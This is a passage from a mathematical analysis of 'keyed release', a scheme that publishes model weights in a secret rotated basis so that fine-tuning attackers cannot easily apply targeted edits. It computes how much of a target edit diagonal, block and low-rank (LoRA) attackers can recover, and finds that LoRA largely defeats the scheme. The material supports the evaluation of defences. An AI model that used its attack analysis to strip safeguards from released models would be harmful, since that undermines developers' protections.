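E⟨Y, RXRᵀ⟩² = ‖X‖²‖Y‖²/N.

*Polynomial-time classical simulation of boson and fermion sampling under thermal loss* (2026) proves a general version of this formula, which also comes from quantum computing.

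Block matrices split in the same way, because the identity and the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of any block matrix are also block matrices. If the block matrices of one kind have K free parameters, they have an orthonormal basis of K matrices. The squared norm of the projection is the sum of K squared inner products, one for each basis matrix. Each averages ‖X‖²/N, so the expected capture for a target of that kind is K/N.

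A symmetric block of size q has q(q + 1)/2 free entries, so H blocks have d(q + 1)/2 in total, and requiring zero trace removes one. An antisymmetric block has q(q − 1)/2 free entries. Setting q = d gives the counts for the full matrix.

| Part of the target | Parameters in all matrices, N | Parameters in block matrices, K | Expected capture, K/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
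| Symmetric, trace-free | (d + 2)(d − 1)/2 | (d(q + 1) − 2)/2 | (d(q + 1) − 2)/((d + 2)(d − 1)) |
| Antisymmetric | d(d − 1)/2 | d(q − 1)/2 | (q − 1)/(d − 1) |

For q = 1, the symmetric formula becomes (2d − 2)/((d + 2)(d − 1)) = 2/(d + 2), which proves the diagonal theorem again without fourth moments. The factor of almost two arises because RD₀Rᵀ is always symmetric, so its squared norm is spread over about d²/2 independent directions instead of d².

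With d = 64 and H = 8, each block has size 8. The symmetric trace-free capture is 574/4,158 (13.8%) and the antisymmetric capture is 7/63 (11.1%), compared with 12.5% under Choi's rule. The next table compares other sizes.

| Width d | Blocks H | Block size q | Symmetric, trace-free | Antisymmetric | 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 32 | 2 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
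| 64 | 8 | 8 | 13.8% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 2 | 32 | 50.7% | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 3.15% | 3.10% | 3.13% |

At large widths, the symmetric figure is about (q + 1)/q times the rule, and the antisymmetric figure is about (q − 1)/q times it. For heads of size 128, the difference is negligible.

The expected capture of a target with several parts is the average of the three rates, weighted by each part's share of the squared norm. If the entries within the blocks are independent random numbers of equal variance, this average is 12.8% for d = 64 and H = 8. That is slightly higher than the value from the rule because block matrices are somewhat more symmetric than matrices in general.

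The rule is less accurate for edits that contain a large uniform part. For example, when an edit switches off one of 32 heads at width 4,096, 1/32 of its squared norm is uniform rescaling, which the attacker captures in full. The attacker can expect to capture 3.15% of the remaining 31/32, for a total of 6.2%, about twice the rule's estimate. As with diagonal edits, half of the captured total is uniform rescaling, unrelated to the chosen head.

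The K/N argument applies to any linear family of trace-free symmetric edits that the attacker fixes without knowing the key. At width 4,096, N is about 8.4 million, so an attacker needs about 4.2 million parameters to expect to recover half of a trace-free diagonal edit. An attacker who knows how the release works also knows that the target is symmetric. Since d(d + 1)/2 parameters are enough to represent any symmetric target, the earlier parameter ratio for complete success falls from d to (d + 1)/2. Low-rank families are not linear and can need far fewer parameters than this.

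### Averages and single keys

In Choi's simulations with randomly sampled rotations, the predicted captures matched the results for both diagonal and block edits. At equal parameter budgets, editors with the key captured the whole target, while attackers using the same kind of edit in the released basis captured a small fraction. Attackers who switched to denser edits recovered more as their budgets grew. These simulations use the same linear setting as the theory, so they confirm the calculations but don't test whether real models meet the assumptions.

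A developer publishes a model under one key, and the capture under that key can be far from the average over keys. The two-dimensional example is an extreme case. *Random unistochastic matrices* (Życzkowski, Kuś and colleagues, 2002) gives the distribution of cos 2θ for a random rotation, which is densest near 1 and −1. The average capture is 50%, but about a fifth of keys give a capture above 90% and another fifth give one below 10%.

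At larger widths, the average capture is enough to give a weak guarantee. Capture is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of keys with a capture above a given level is at most the average divided by that level. At width 4,096, a trace-free diagonal edit has a capture above 5% for at most 1% of keys.

The true share is far smaller for edits that involve many features. If the diagonal entries of M* behave like independent normal variables, the relative standard deviation of the capture across keys is about √(2/d). At width 64 this is 18%, so about two thirds of keys give captures between 2.5% and 3.6%. At width 4,096 the relative standard deviation is 2%.

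A rigorous version uses the concentration of measure, which *SGD in the Large* (2021) applies to random orthogonal matrices. If a function of the key changes by at most L per unit of Frobenius distance between keys, the probability that it differs from its mean by more than t is at most about

2 exp(−κdt²/L²),

where κ is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The square root of the capture is such a function, with L equal to twice the largest absolute entry of D₀ divided by ‖D₀‖. If every entry is 1 or −1, L is 2/√d. A capture above 1% at width 4,096 then requires a deviation of almost 0.08, and its probability is at most about 2 exp(−25,000κ). For an edit that strengthens one feature and weakens another equally, the exponent shrinks to about −12κ. The bound is therefore much more useful for edits spread over many features.

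These statements all apply to a target fixed before the developer draws the key. An attacker who would accept any of several behaviours might benefit by choosing the one that the key hides least well. For a given key, let S be the matrix of squared entries, S_ij = R_ij². The diagonal of RD₀Rᵀ is S multiplied by the list of c's. The largest singular value of S is 1 and corresponds to uniform rescaling. The square of the second-largest singular value is the highest capture that any trace-free diagonal target can have under this key.

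Życzkowski and colleagues found numerically, for complex rotations, that the second singular value shrinks as the matrix grows. For real rotations, treating the entries of S as independent random numbers gives an estimate of 8/d for the square of this value. This is four times the average capture but only 0.2% at width 4,096, so a typical key at that width should hide every trace-free diagonal edit from a diagonal attacker.

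Some keys completely hide a trace-free diagonal edit from the released diagonal. If every entry of R is 1/√d or −1/√d, all entries of S equal 1/d, and every weighted average on the released diagonal becomes the plain average of the c's, which is zero for a trace-free edit. The 45-degree rotation is an example at d = 2, and such matrices exist for every width that is a power of two. Choi proposes, as future work, choosing keys that minimise the projection onto known edit families, and these flat keys reach the minimum for diagonal edits. However, an informed attacker could undo a fixed, publicly known matrix.

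A key that is perfect against diagonal edits can also fail completely against block edits. For d = 4, let the key be the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. It turns the diagonal edit with entries 1, −1, 1, −1 into a matrix that swaps the first hidden coordinate with the second and the third with the fourth. A diagonal attacker captures none of this edit, but an attacker with two blocks of size 2 captures all of it. Over random keys, the same block attacker captures 56% on average.

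If the entries are 1, 1, −1, −1 instead, the released edit swaps the first coordinate with the third and the second with the fourth. The diagonal and block attackers then capture none of the edit, while an attacker who can change any four entries captures all of it. Because the developer knows the key, they can compute these captures before release and draw another key if any is too high.

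## Low-rank edits in one matrix and across layers

A secret rotation defeats diagonal and block edits because it moves most of the target into entries they cannot change. Low-rank edits can change every entry and are restricted only in rank, so how much of the target they can capture depends on its singular values, which a rotation does not change.

### The best edit of a given rank

The singular value decomposition writes the target as a sum of rank-one pieces,

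M* = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ,

with the singular values σ in descending order. The output directions u have length one and are at right angles to one another, and so are the input directions v. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem states that the first r pieces together form a nearest matrix of rank at most r. The capture of this edit is

(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

Erhard Schmidt proved a version of the low-rank approximation theorem for integral operators in 1907. Eckart and Young published the matrix version in 1936, and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged.

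For the Frobenius norm, the proof is short. The rows of a matrix of rank at most r all lie in some r-dimensional subspace. Let Q be the matrix that projects vectors onto this subspace. The matrices whose rows lie in it form a linear family, and the member nearest to M* is M*Q, which projects each row of the target. The capture is therefore ‖M*Q‖²/‖M*‖². Since the u's are at right angles,

‖M*Q‖² = σ₁²‖Qv₁‖² + … + σ_d²‖Qv_d‖².

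Each weight ‖Qv_i‖² lies between 0 and 1, because a projection cannot lengthen a vector. The weights add up to the trace of Q, which is r. The weighted sum is therefore largest when the r largest singular values have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Keeping the first r pieces gives these weights. The best edit is unique unless σ_r and σ_{r+1} are equal and nonzero.

The shape of the spectrum makes a large difference:

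| Singular values | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 73% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

A flat spectrum is the worst case for the attacker. The mean of the r largest squared singular values is at least the mean of all k nonzero ones, so the best rank-r edit captures at least r/k of the squared Frobenius norm of any rank-k target.

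### Rank in a hidden basis

Suppose an editor would add UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each, to a weight matrix W. The developer instead publishes SWT⁻¹, where S and T are invertible matrices that change the basis on the output and input sides. In the new basis the same edit is

S(UVᵀ)T⁻¹ = (SU)(T⁻ᵀV)ᵀ,

where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of T⁻¹. This is again a product of two factors with r columns, so the rank has not risen. It has not fallen either, because changing back to the original basis would then have to raise it. Choi calls this rank invariance the "central boundary" of the keyed release.

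If the change of basis is a rotation R, the singular values also stay the same. The rotated target is

RM*Rᵀ = σ₁(Ru₁)(Rv₁)ᵀ + … + σ_d(Ru_d)(Rv_d)ᵀ,

and the vectors Ru_i and Rv_i still have length one and are still at right angles. This is therefore the singular value decomposition of the rotated target, with the same σ's as before. A low-rank attacker captures the same share under every key, so the hidden basis costs this attacker nothing in capture.

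In the earlier two-dimensional example, the released target had rows (0.28, 0.96) and (0.96, −0.28), and the best diagonal edit captured 8% of its squared norm. Both singular values are 1, so the best rank-one edit captures 50%. One such edit has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). It matches none of the four entries, but its squared distance from the target is 1, half the target's squared norm of 2.

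A key that is invertible but not orthogonal can change the singular values. Take the matrix that swaps two coordinates, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a key that multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The released target has rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0), and its singular values are 10 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. Measured in the plain Frobenius norm, the rank-one capture rises from 50% to 99.99%, but the attacker can only reach the same functions as before, because each rank-one edit of the released model computes the same function as some rank-one edit of the original. The plain norm is a poor measure of output error in the stretched basis, and a weighted norm would correct for this.

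### The cost of full recovery

Choi concludes that low-rank attackers recover the whole edit once r reaches the target's rank, and the report's simulations show this. The rank of a diagonal edit is the number of its nonzero entries, so the rank an attacker needs depends on how many hidden features the edit changes.

An attacker needs the most parameters when the edit changes all features equally strongly. At width 64, let half the diagonal entries be 1 and the other half −1, so that all 64 singular values are 1. The next table compares attackers on this target, counting both the free parameters, r(2d − r), and the numbers that LoRA stores, 2dr.

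| Edit | Free parameters | Numbers stored | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, with the key | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Diagonal, without the key | 64 | 64 | 3.0% on average |
| Rank 1 | 127 | 128 | 1.6% |
| Rank 2 | 252 | 256 | 3.1% |
| Rank 16 | 1,792 | 2,048 | 25% |
| Rank 32 | 3,072 | 4,096 | 50% |
| Rank 64 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 100% |

Low rank is an inefficient choice against this target. An attacker needs rank 2, with about four times as many parameters as the exposed diagonal, to do slightly better than the diagonal, which recovers almost nothing. At rank 32, LoRA stores as many numbers as the full matrix has entries but captures half as much. An attacker who wants to capture more than that would use less storage by training the full matrix.

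The last row corresponds to the roughly 2d² parameters in Choi's cost table, which counts both square LoRA factors. For a sparse diagonal edit that changes s features, rank s is enough, so each factor has d rows and s columns. Together they have 2ds parameters, the table's other figure.

This takes few parameters when s is small. At width 4,096, a rank-16 edit stores 131,072 numbers per matrix and can reproduce any diagonal edit of up to 16 hidden features under every key. That is 8,192 times the 16 numbers the key holder needs, but practitioners routinely train LoRA edits of this size. A hidden basis therefore gives little protection against LoRA when the useful edit involves few features.

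Some methods reach higher ranks without storing more numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) analyses edits formed by multiplying two rank-r matrices entry by entry. The products include every matrix of rank at most r and some of rank up to r². With r = 8 and d = 64, the rank can reach 64, but the at most 1,920 free parameters are too few to cover all 64 by 64 matrices. A given flat target may therefore still be out of reach. A secret rotation has no effect on what ordinary LoRA can capture, but it can affect what this family captures beyond rank r, because entry-by-entry multiplication depends on the basis.

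### Several linear layers

Attackers rarely edit just one matrix. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) shows what low-rank edits can achieve together when each layer of a network receives one.

Their simplest case is a linear network with L square weight matrices, which multiplies its input by W_L⋯W₁. The attacker wants it to multiply by a different matrix, W̄. The discrepancy is

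E = W̄ − W_L⋯W₁.

The attacker may add an edit Δ_l of rank at most R to each W_l. Zeng and Lee measure the remaining error in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value, or the most by which it can stretch a vector of length one. Under an invertibility assumption, they prove that the smallest possible error is

σ_{RL+1}(E),

the singular value of the discrepancy that comes after the RL largest. The ranks add up: L edits of rank R do as well as a single edit of rank RL applied to the whole product. If RL is at least the rank of E, the match is exact.

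Two layers are enough to show how the proof works. The edits change the product by

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁).

Each term on the right has an edit of rank at most R as a factor, so each term has rank at most R and their sum has rank at most 2R. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the spectral-norm distance between E and any such change is at least σ_{2R+1}(E).

It remains to show that some pair of edits gets this close. Take the first 2R pieces of the singular value decomposition of E, and let E₁ be the sum of the first R pieces and E₂ the sum of the other R. The attacker needs W₂Δ₁ = E₁ and Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁) = E₂. The solutions are

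Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and Δ₂ = E₂(W₁ + Δ₁)⁻¹.

Both have rank at most R, because multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves rank unchanged. For L layers, the change in the product splits into L terms in the same way, and the attacker solves for the edits in order from the input.

The solutions exist only if W₂ and W₁ + Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹(W₂W₁ + E₁) are both invertible. Zeng and Lee therefore assume that all the original matrices are invertible, and that the original product stays invertible after adding the first r pieces of E, for every r up to R(L − 1). This holds with probability 1 if the entries of all the matrices come from continuous random distributions. A matrix is singular only when its determinant is zero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the entries, which random entries almost never make zero.

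A small example shows how the ranks of edits to two matrices can add. Let both original matrices be the 2 by 2 identity I, and let the target be −I, so E = −2I has rank 2. Changing the top-left entry of W₁ to −1 is a rank-one edit, and so is changing the bottom-right entry of W₂ to −1. With both edits, the product is −I. If both original matrices are zero instead, the assumption fails. The edited product is then Δ₂Δ₁, which has rank at most 1 and so cannot equal −I.

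Zeng and Lee's edits change the product by exactly the first RL singular components of E, which is the best rank-RL approximation to E in the Frobenius norm. The capture of E is therefore the one-matrix formula with r = RL. If E has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, rank-one edits of two layers capture 91%, while a rank-one edit of one layer captures 73%.

The secret key drops out of this result entirely. In Choi's linear model, an attacker can edit the two published matrices themselves instead of inserting a matrix between them. The discrepancy is then

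B′M*A′ = BRᵀ(RDRᵀ)RA = BDA,

which does not contain R. If A and B are square and invertible and D has rank 64, rank-32 edits of both matrices are enough in general, whatever the key.

Spreading an edit over layers lowers the rank each matrix needs but not the total storage. For a discrepancy of rank 64 at width 64, one LoRA edit of rank 64 stores 8,192 numbers, and eight edits of rank 8 also store 8,192. A limit on the rank of each edit is therefore much weaker if the attacker may edit many matrices. The attacker can also distribute the ranks unevenly, since Zeng and Lee show that only their sum matters.

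The theorem doesn't limit the size of the edits, which can be a serious omission because the formula for Δ₁ contains W₂⁻¹. If W₂ shrinks vectors in some direction by a factor of 100, Δ₁ has to be 100 times as large as the output change it produces in that direction. An attacker who has to keep edits small may not be able to use this solution.

### ReLU networks

ReLU, a common nonlinear function between layers, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Zeng and Lee extend their result to ReLU networks by letting the attacker also change the biases, which are constants that each layer adds before applying ReLU. If the inputs are bounded, large enough biases keep every number in the first L − 1 layers positive, so ReLU has no effect and these layers act like linear ones. The last layer's bias then removes the accumulated shift.

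With this method, L layers can imitate a single ReLU layer with weight matrix W̄. The expected squared error of the outputs is at most

tr(Σ) × σ_{RL+1}(E)²,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over inputs x, so its trace is their average squared length. The bound holds because the remaining discrepancy stretches an input by at most σ_{RL+1}(E), and the final ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors. Zeng and Lee's version has the Frobenius norm of Σ in place of the trace, because their proof treats the two as equal for symmetric matrices. They can differ a lot: for the 64 by 64 identity matrix the norm is 8 and the trace 64. Only the trace is safe in general.

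For a target with several layers, Zeng and Lee divide the released network into groups of consecutive layers and use each group to imitate one target layer. If the released network has L layers and the target L̄, each group has M = L/L̄ layers (rounded down if necessary). An exact match is possible when R is at least the largest rank of any group's discrepancy, divided by M. That discrepancy has rank at most the width D, so it is always enough to have

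R ≥ D × L̄/L,

that is, the width times the ratio of the target's depth to the released model's depth, given the same kind of invertibility assumption as before.

For example, a released network of width 4,096 with 32 layers can imitate any four-layer network of the same width with edits of rank 512, even if the released network has random weights. The edits contain about 134 million numbers, twice as many as the four-layer network's weight matrices. At this rank, the attacker is in effect writing a new network into the old one, and switching off the ReLUs destroys whatever the old one computed.

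When an attacker wants to modify a capable model, the target usually has the same depth as the released model, so M = 1 and ranks no longer add across layers. Under the theorem, each layer's edit then needs the rank of that layer's own target change. This result is still useful if those changes have low rank, but the edits need as much rank as they would if each matrix were treated separately.

When R is below the threshold, Zeng and Lee bound the error by summing the groups' errors, each multiplied by the largest weight norm raised to a power that depends on how many layers follow the group. This bound can be very loose. An orthogonal matrix of width 4,096 never lengthens a vector, but its Frobenius norm is 64. If three such layers follow the first layer, the bound multiplies an error there by at least 64³, or 262,144, although those layers would not enlarge it.

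Which layers the attacker may edit also matters. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random ReLU network stays fixed, then with probability 1 no change to the later layers can turn the network into a given one-layer target. The first layer maps some different inputs to all zeros, so the later layers must give those inputs the same output. Low-rank edits of every layer can succeed with far fewer parameters because they also change the first layer.

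### Transformers

A transformer's attention layer multiplies the hidden state of each token (a word or part of one) by each of three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention probabilities. The layer then averages the values, weighted by these probabilities, and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

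In each attention head, the query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, and the value and output matrices affect the head's output only through theirs. Zeng and Lee match these products instead of the individual matrices. The attacker can edit both factors of each product, and the ranks of the two edits add up, so the required rank is half the largest rank among the discrepancies between the two models' products. No discrepancy has rank above the embedding size D (the width of the hidden states), so edits of rank D/2, rounded up if necessary, are enough to turn one transformer into any other of the same size, again under an invertibility assumption that random weights satisfy with probability 1.

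At D = 4,096, this threshold is 2,048, and a LoRA edit of that rank stores 4,096² numbers, as many as the full matrix. But if an attacker's target changes each product by a matrix of rank 16, rank 8 is enough.

The proof also simplifies the architecture by leaving out normalisation layers and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and making every weight matrix D by D. The method lets a block's output differ from the target's by a linear transformation and corrects for this in the next block. A skip connection would carry part of the hidden state past the step that causes the difference, so the same correction would not work unchanged. The form of the softmax matters less because the method matches the scores that go into it, and *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (2025) proves a similar existence result for transformers with a modified softmax.

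Assuming square matrices is a more important simplification, since a real attention head is much narrower than the hidden state. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) examines how this affects the sum of ranks. Edits of rank r_Q to the queries and r_K to the keys still change the score matrix by at most rank r_Q + r_K. But not every change of that rank is possible, because the rank of the edited score matrix can't exceed the head's width. Suppose a head of width 1 has a score matrix with a single 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the attacker wants to add another 1 on the diagonal. The desired change has rank 1, but the result would have rank 2, so no edit of the query and key matrices can produce it. The sum of ranks is therefore a valid upper limit on the rank of an attacker's change, but the attacker can't always reach it.

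Conangla Planes also gives bounds for ranks below the threshold, which Zeng and Lee left open for transformers. The setting is one head whose queries alone the attacker edits, with a target that some full-rank query edit would produce exactly. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the edited head's attention probabilities are from the target's. Let T_r be the sum of the squared singular values beyond the r largest, after weighting the target edit by the queries and keys that occur in the task. If the queries and keys vary independently, the best rank-r edit has an error of at most the smaller of

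T_r/4 and √(2T_r).

For weighted singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, this gives at most 1.5 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2, 0.25 at rank 3 and zero at rank 4.

A lower bound would be more useful to a defender because it would prove that a given rank is not enough. The available lower bound is proportional to the smaller of T_r and √T_r, but the constant can be tiny because it shrinks with the smallest attention probability in the target, which is very small for long texts. For one plausible set of values, with a smallest probability of 1%, Conangla Planes calculates that the two bounds may differ by a factor of about 20,000. In the example above, the lower bound at rank 1 would then be about 0.0002, too small to rule out a nearly perfect rank-one attack.

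Softmax can even lower the rank an attacker needs. When one score is far above the others, its probability is close to 1 and raising the score further hardly changes it, so the attacker doesn't have to match the target's scores exactly. Conangla Planes constructs a family of targets whose exact scores need rank k, but whose attention probabilities in the limit of very large scores need only rank k − ⌊k/3⌋. For k = 9, the rank falls from 9 to 6. These targets are artificial, and it is unknown how often a similar reduction is possible for real attention heads.

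Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The same pair of edits therefore has to fit a different score matrix at each distance between tokens. The change in scores at each distance still has rank at most r_Q + r_K, but the spectrum of a single matrix no longer describes the whole task, and Conangla Planes' formula for joint query and key edits does not directly apply.

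### Edits that training can find

All these results concern whether a good edit exists. Zeng and Lee calculate theirs from the target's weights, which an attacker normally does not have. In small experiments with networks of width 16, they compared their constructed edits with edits trained by gradient descent. For linear networks the two agreed well, as expected if the formula gives the true minimum. When a four-layer ReLU network was edited to match a two-layer one, training did better at ranks up to about 4. The construction forces the intermediate results of the two networks to agree, which is more than the task requires. At higher ranks the construction did better, with a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁸ against 10⁻⁴ for training. In transformers, training also did better at low ranks, but it improved little as the rank increased, and the construction overtook it.

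The paper's tests on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, illustrate how much the starting point matters. After rank-6 LoRA training on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model reached 86.8% accuracy and a randomly initialised copy reached 54.4%. With rank 2, the pretrained model still reached 86.1%. The model's embedding size is 768, so the general threshold would be rank 384. Pretraining evidently brings a model close enough to many useful targets that a tiny fraction of that rank is enough. This makes a defender's job harder, because a capable released model is the kind of starting point from which low-rank edits work well.

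*Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) includes training in the theory by analysing gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It derives the final loss and approximation error for each rank. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) addresses the amount of data, and notes that Zeng and Lee's theorem describes what an edit of a given rank can express, not how many examples are needed to learn it.

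Limited data can also reduce the rank an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker only wants the right outputs on a fixed set of training examples. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden states that enter the edited weight matrix on those examples, and let Q project onto the space they span. For any edit T, the edit TQ gives the same outputs as T on those examples, since QH = H, and its rank is at most the rank of H. If there are ten independent hidden states, an edit of rank at most 10 is therefore enough, even if the matrix is thousands of entries wide. T and TQ may still give different outputs on other inputs.

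Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, apply this idea to attention. They study training with a penalty on the sum of the edit's singular values and prove that, among the best solutions, there is always one of limited rank. For a query edit in one head, the rank is at most the smallest of four numbers:

- the width of the head;
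- the rank of the hidden states that produce the queries;
- the rank of the hidden states that produce the keys;
- the number of key positions minus one, added up over the training examples.

The "minus one" arises because adding the same constant to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged. An earlier result by Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) limits the rank r by r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN, for N examples with K outputs each. With 1,000 examples and one output each, the rank is at most 44. However, this result assumes that the network behaves linearly around its original weights, an assumption Nguyen-Chi and colleagues do not need.

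They tested their bound on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with attention heads of width 128, by editing the query weights of one head in each of two layers. On three language-understanding tasks, edits with ranks at or above the estimated threshold reached almost the same training loss as full fine-tuning of the same weights, while lower ranks gave visibly higher losses. With many training examples, the estimated threshold rose to the full rank of 128, so the bound allows a lower rank only when the attacker has little data.

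Even with enough rank, training may not find the best edit. For every rank from 2 upwards, Nguyen-Chi and colleagues construct a smooth loss function for which making no edit is a local minimum of the penalised loss, so every small edit increases that loss although a larger one would reduce it. The construction is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that raising the rank removes such local minima.

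## Projection when some directions matter more than others

The captures calculated so far assume that Σ and G, the two matrices in the output loss tr(G(M − M*)Σ(M − M*)ᵀ), are multiples of the identity, which they are not in a real model. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the mean square of one hidden coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two. Large errors in the weights applied to a rarely active coordinate therefore add little to the loss. G weights errors in the output by direction, so if the later layers don't use some direction of the hidden state, errors in that direction add nothing to the loss.

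Suppose the target is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, G is the identity, and Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The second coordinate is then typically ten times as large as the first. Without an edit, the loss is 3² × 1 + 1² × 100 = 109. The best rank-one edit in the plain Frobenius norm keeps the 3 and captures 90% of the target, but it reduces the loss by only 9, or 8%. Keeping the 1 instead reduces the loss by 100, or 92%, although it captures only 10% of the target in the plain norm.

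The weighted capture of an edit is the share of output error it removes, 1 − L(M)/L(0), and the weighted residual is the rest. The more uneven the weights are, the more the weighted and plain residuals can differ. Divide the largest eigenvalue of Σ (its strength along its strongest axis) by the smallest, do the same for G, and let κ be the product of the two ratios. The weighted residual is between 1/κ and κ times the plain one. In the example, κ is 100, the plain residual is 10% and the weighted residual is 92%. If a model hardly uses some directions, κ is very large and the plain residual is a poor guide to the output error.

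### Diagonal edits

Let D be a diagonal edit whose entries form the list d. Raising d_i changes the loss at a rate of twice the i-th diagonal entry of G(D − M*)Σ, so at the best edit all these entries are zero. Since Σ is symmetric, the i-th diagonal entry of GDΣ is the sum of G_ijΣ_ij d_j over all j. The best edit therefore solves

(G∘Σ)d = diag(GM*Σ),

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and diag lists a matrix's diagonal. There is exactly one solution if G and Σ are invertible.

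If G and Σ are both diagonal, the solution is still to copy the target's diagonal. Unequal importance alone changes nothing for this attacker, but correlations do. With G equal to the identity,

d_i = (M*_i1Σ_1i + … + M*_idΣ_di)/Σ_ii.

The ratio Σ_ji/Σ_ii is the slope of the best linear prediction of coordinate j from coordinate i. The ith diagonal entry therefore also accounts for the part of the off-diagonal entries' contribution to row i's output that can be predicted linearly from coordinate i.

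This can undo the protection of a hidden basis. For example, suppose an edit with diagonal entries 1 and −1 acts on two uncorrelated features with mean squares 1.9 and 0.1. A 45-degree rotation turns the edit into the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its diagonal entries are zero, so the plain diagonal capture is zero. But the rotation also turns Σ into the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The formula then gives a diagonal edit with both entries 0.9, which removes 81% of the output error.

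The edit is a uniform rescaling, which Choi's trace-free condition no longer excludes. When feature i has mean square s_i, the relevant average of the diagonal entries c_i weights each one by s_i, and here that average is 0.9. More generally, if the original features are uncorrelated and G is the identity, the best uniform rescaling removes a share

(s₁c₁ + … + s_d c_d)² / ((s₁ + … + s_d)(s₁c₁² + … + s_d c_d²))

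of the output error under every key. Weighted capture can flatter an attacker too, however. The target switches the weak feature off, whereas the attacker's edit nearly doubles it. Someone who wanted that feature gone has achieved the opposite.

Other linear families lead to similar systems, with one equation per free parameter. Pythagoras's theorem still holds when the inner product of X and Y is defined as tr(GXΣYᵀ), so the weighted capture is again the squared norm of the projection divided by the squared norm of the target, both measured in the weighted norm.

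### Low-rank edits

For low-rank edits, a change of variables reduces the weighted problem to the unweighted one. Let G^½ and Σ^½ be the symmetric square roots of G and Σ. The loss is then ‖G^½(M − M*)Σ^½‖², an ordinary squared Frobenius distance between two transformed matrices. If G and Σ are invertible, the transformation preserves rank, and the best edit takes three steps:

1. Whiten the target on both sides: T = G^½M*Σ^½.
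2. Keep the r largest singular values of T, which gives T_r.
3. Undo the whitening: M = G^(−½)T_rΣ^(−½).

The weighted capture is the share of T's squared singular values that the second step keeps. In the opening example, T is diagonal with entries 3 and 10, so a rank-one edit now keeps the second coordinate. Whitening must come before truncation because it cannot restore directions that truncation has discarded.

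*COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) quotes the general theorem, which Manton, Mahony and Hua published in 2003. A general quadratic loss on the error M − M* is eᵀQe, where the vector e lists the error's entries and Q has a row and a column for each entry. The closed form applies when Q is a Kronecker product of two positive definite matrices, G and Σ, so the weight linking entry (i, j) to entry (k, l) is G_ik × Σ_jl.

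Invertible keys don't change the weighted capture of a low-rank edit, even when they stretch the hidden space. In the earlier example of a stretched coordinate, if G and Σ were the identity before the change of basis, whitening restores both singular values to 1, and the rank-one capture is again 50%.

Uneven inputs can make low-rank edits much more effective. In the earlier example of a flat target of width 64, all singular values are 1, so if G is the identity, the squared singular values of the whitened target are the eigenvalues of Σ. The table compares equal eigenvalues with eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/64.

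| Rank of the edit | Weighted capture, equal eigenvalues | Weighted capture, eigenvalues falling as 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 16 | 25% | 71% |
| 32 | 50% | 86% |

The 1/k pattern is only an illustration, but *GlowQ* (2026), a paper on correcting rounding errors in compressed language models, reports strongly uneven inputs. At a fixed rank, whitening captured substantially more of the error matrices' squared norm than plain truncation.

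### Where the weights come from

Most of this mathematics comes from work on compressing models, where a weight matrix is replaced with a low-rank one that changes the outputs as little as possible. The original matrix plays the role of the attacker's target change. *QERA* (2024) is closer to the attacker's problem because it fits a low-rank correction to the difference between a model's original and rounded weights. It also points out that minimising the error in the weights does not minimise the error in the layer's outputs. The formulas carry over because the objective is the same. The main difference is that an attacker usually has to learn the target, which is known exactly in compression.

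In a transformer, many layers follow the edited one, so G cannot come from a single output matrix. *GA-SVD* (2026) expands the loss to second order in the layer's output, drops the first-order term, and replaces the curvature with the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Multiplying separate averages for inputs and gradients is exact only if the two vary independently. In *Mind the Approximation*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) found substantial dependence between inputs and gradients in a vision transformer.

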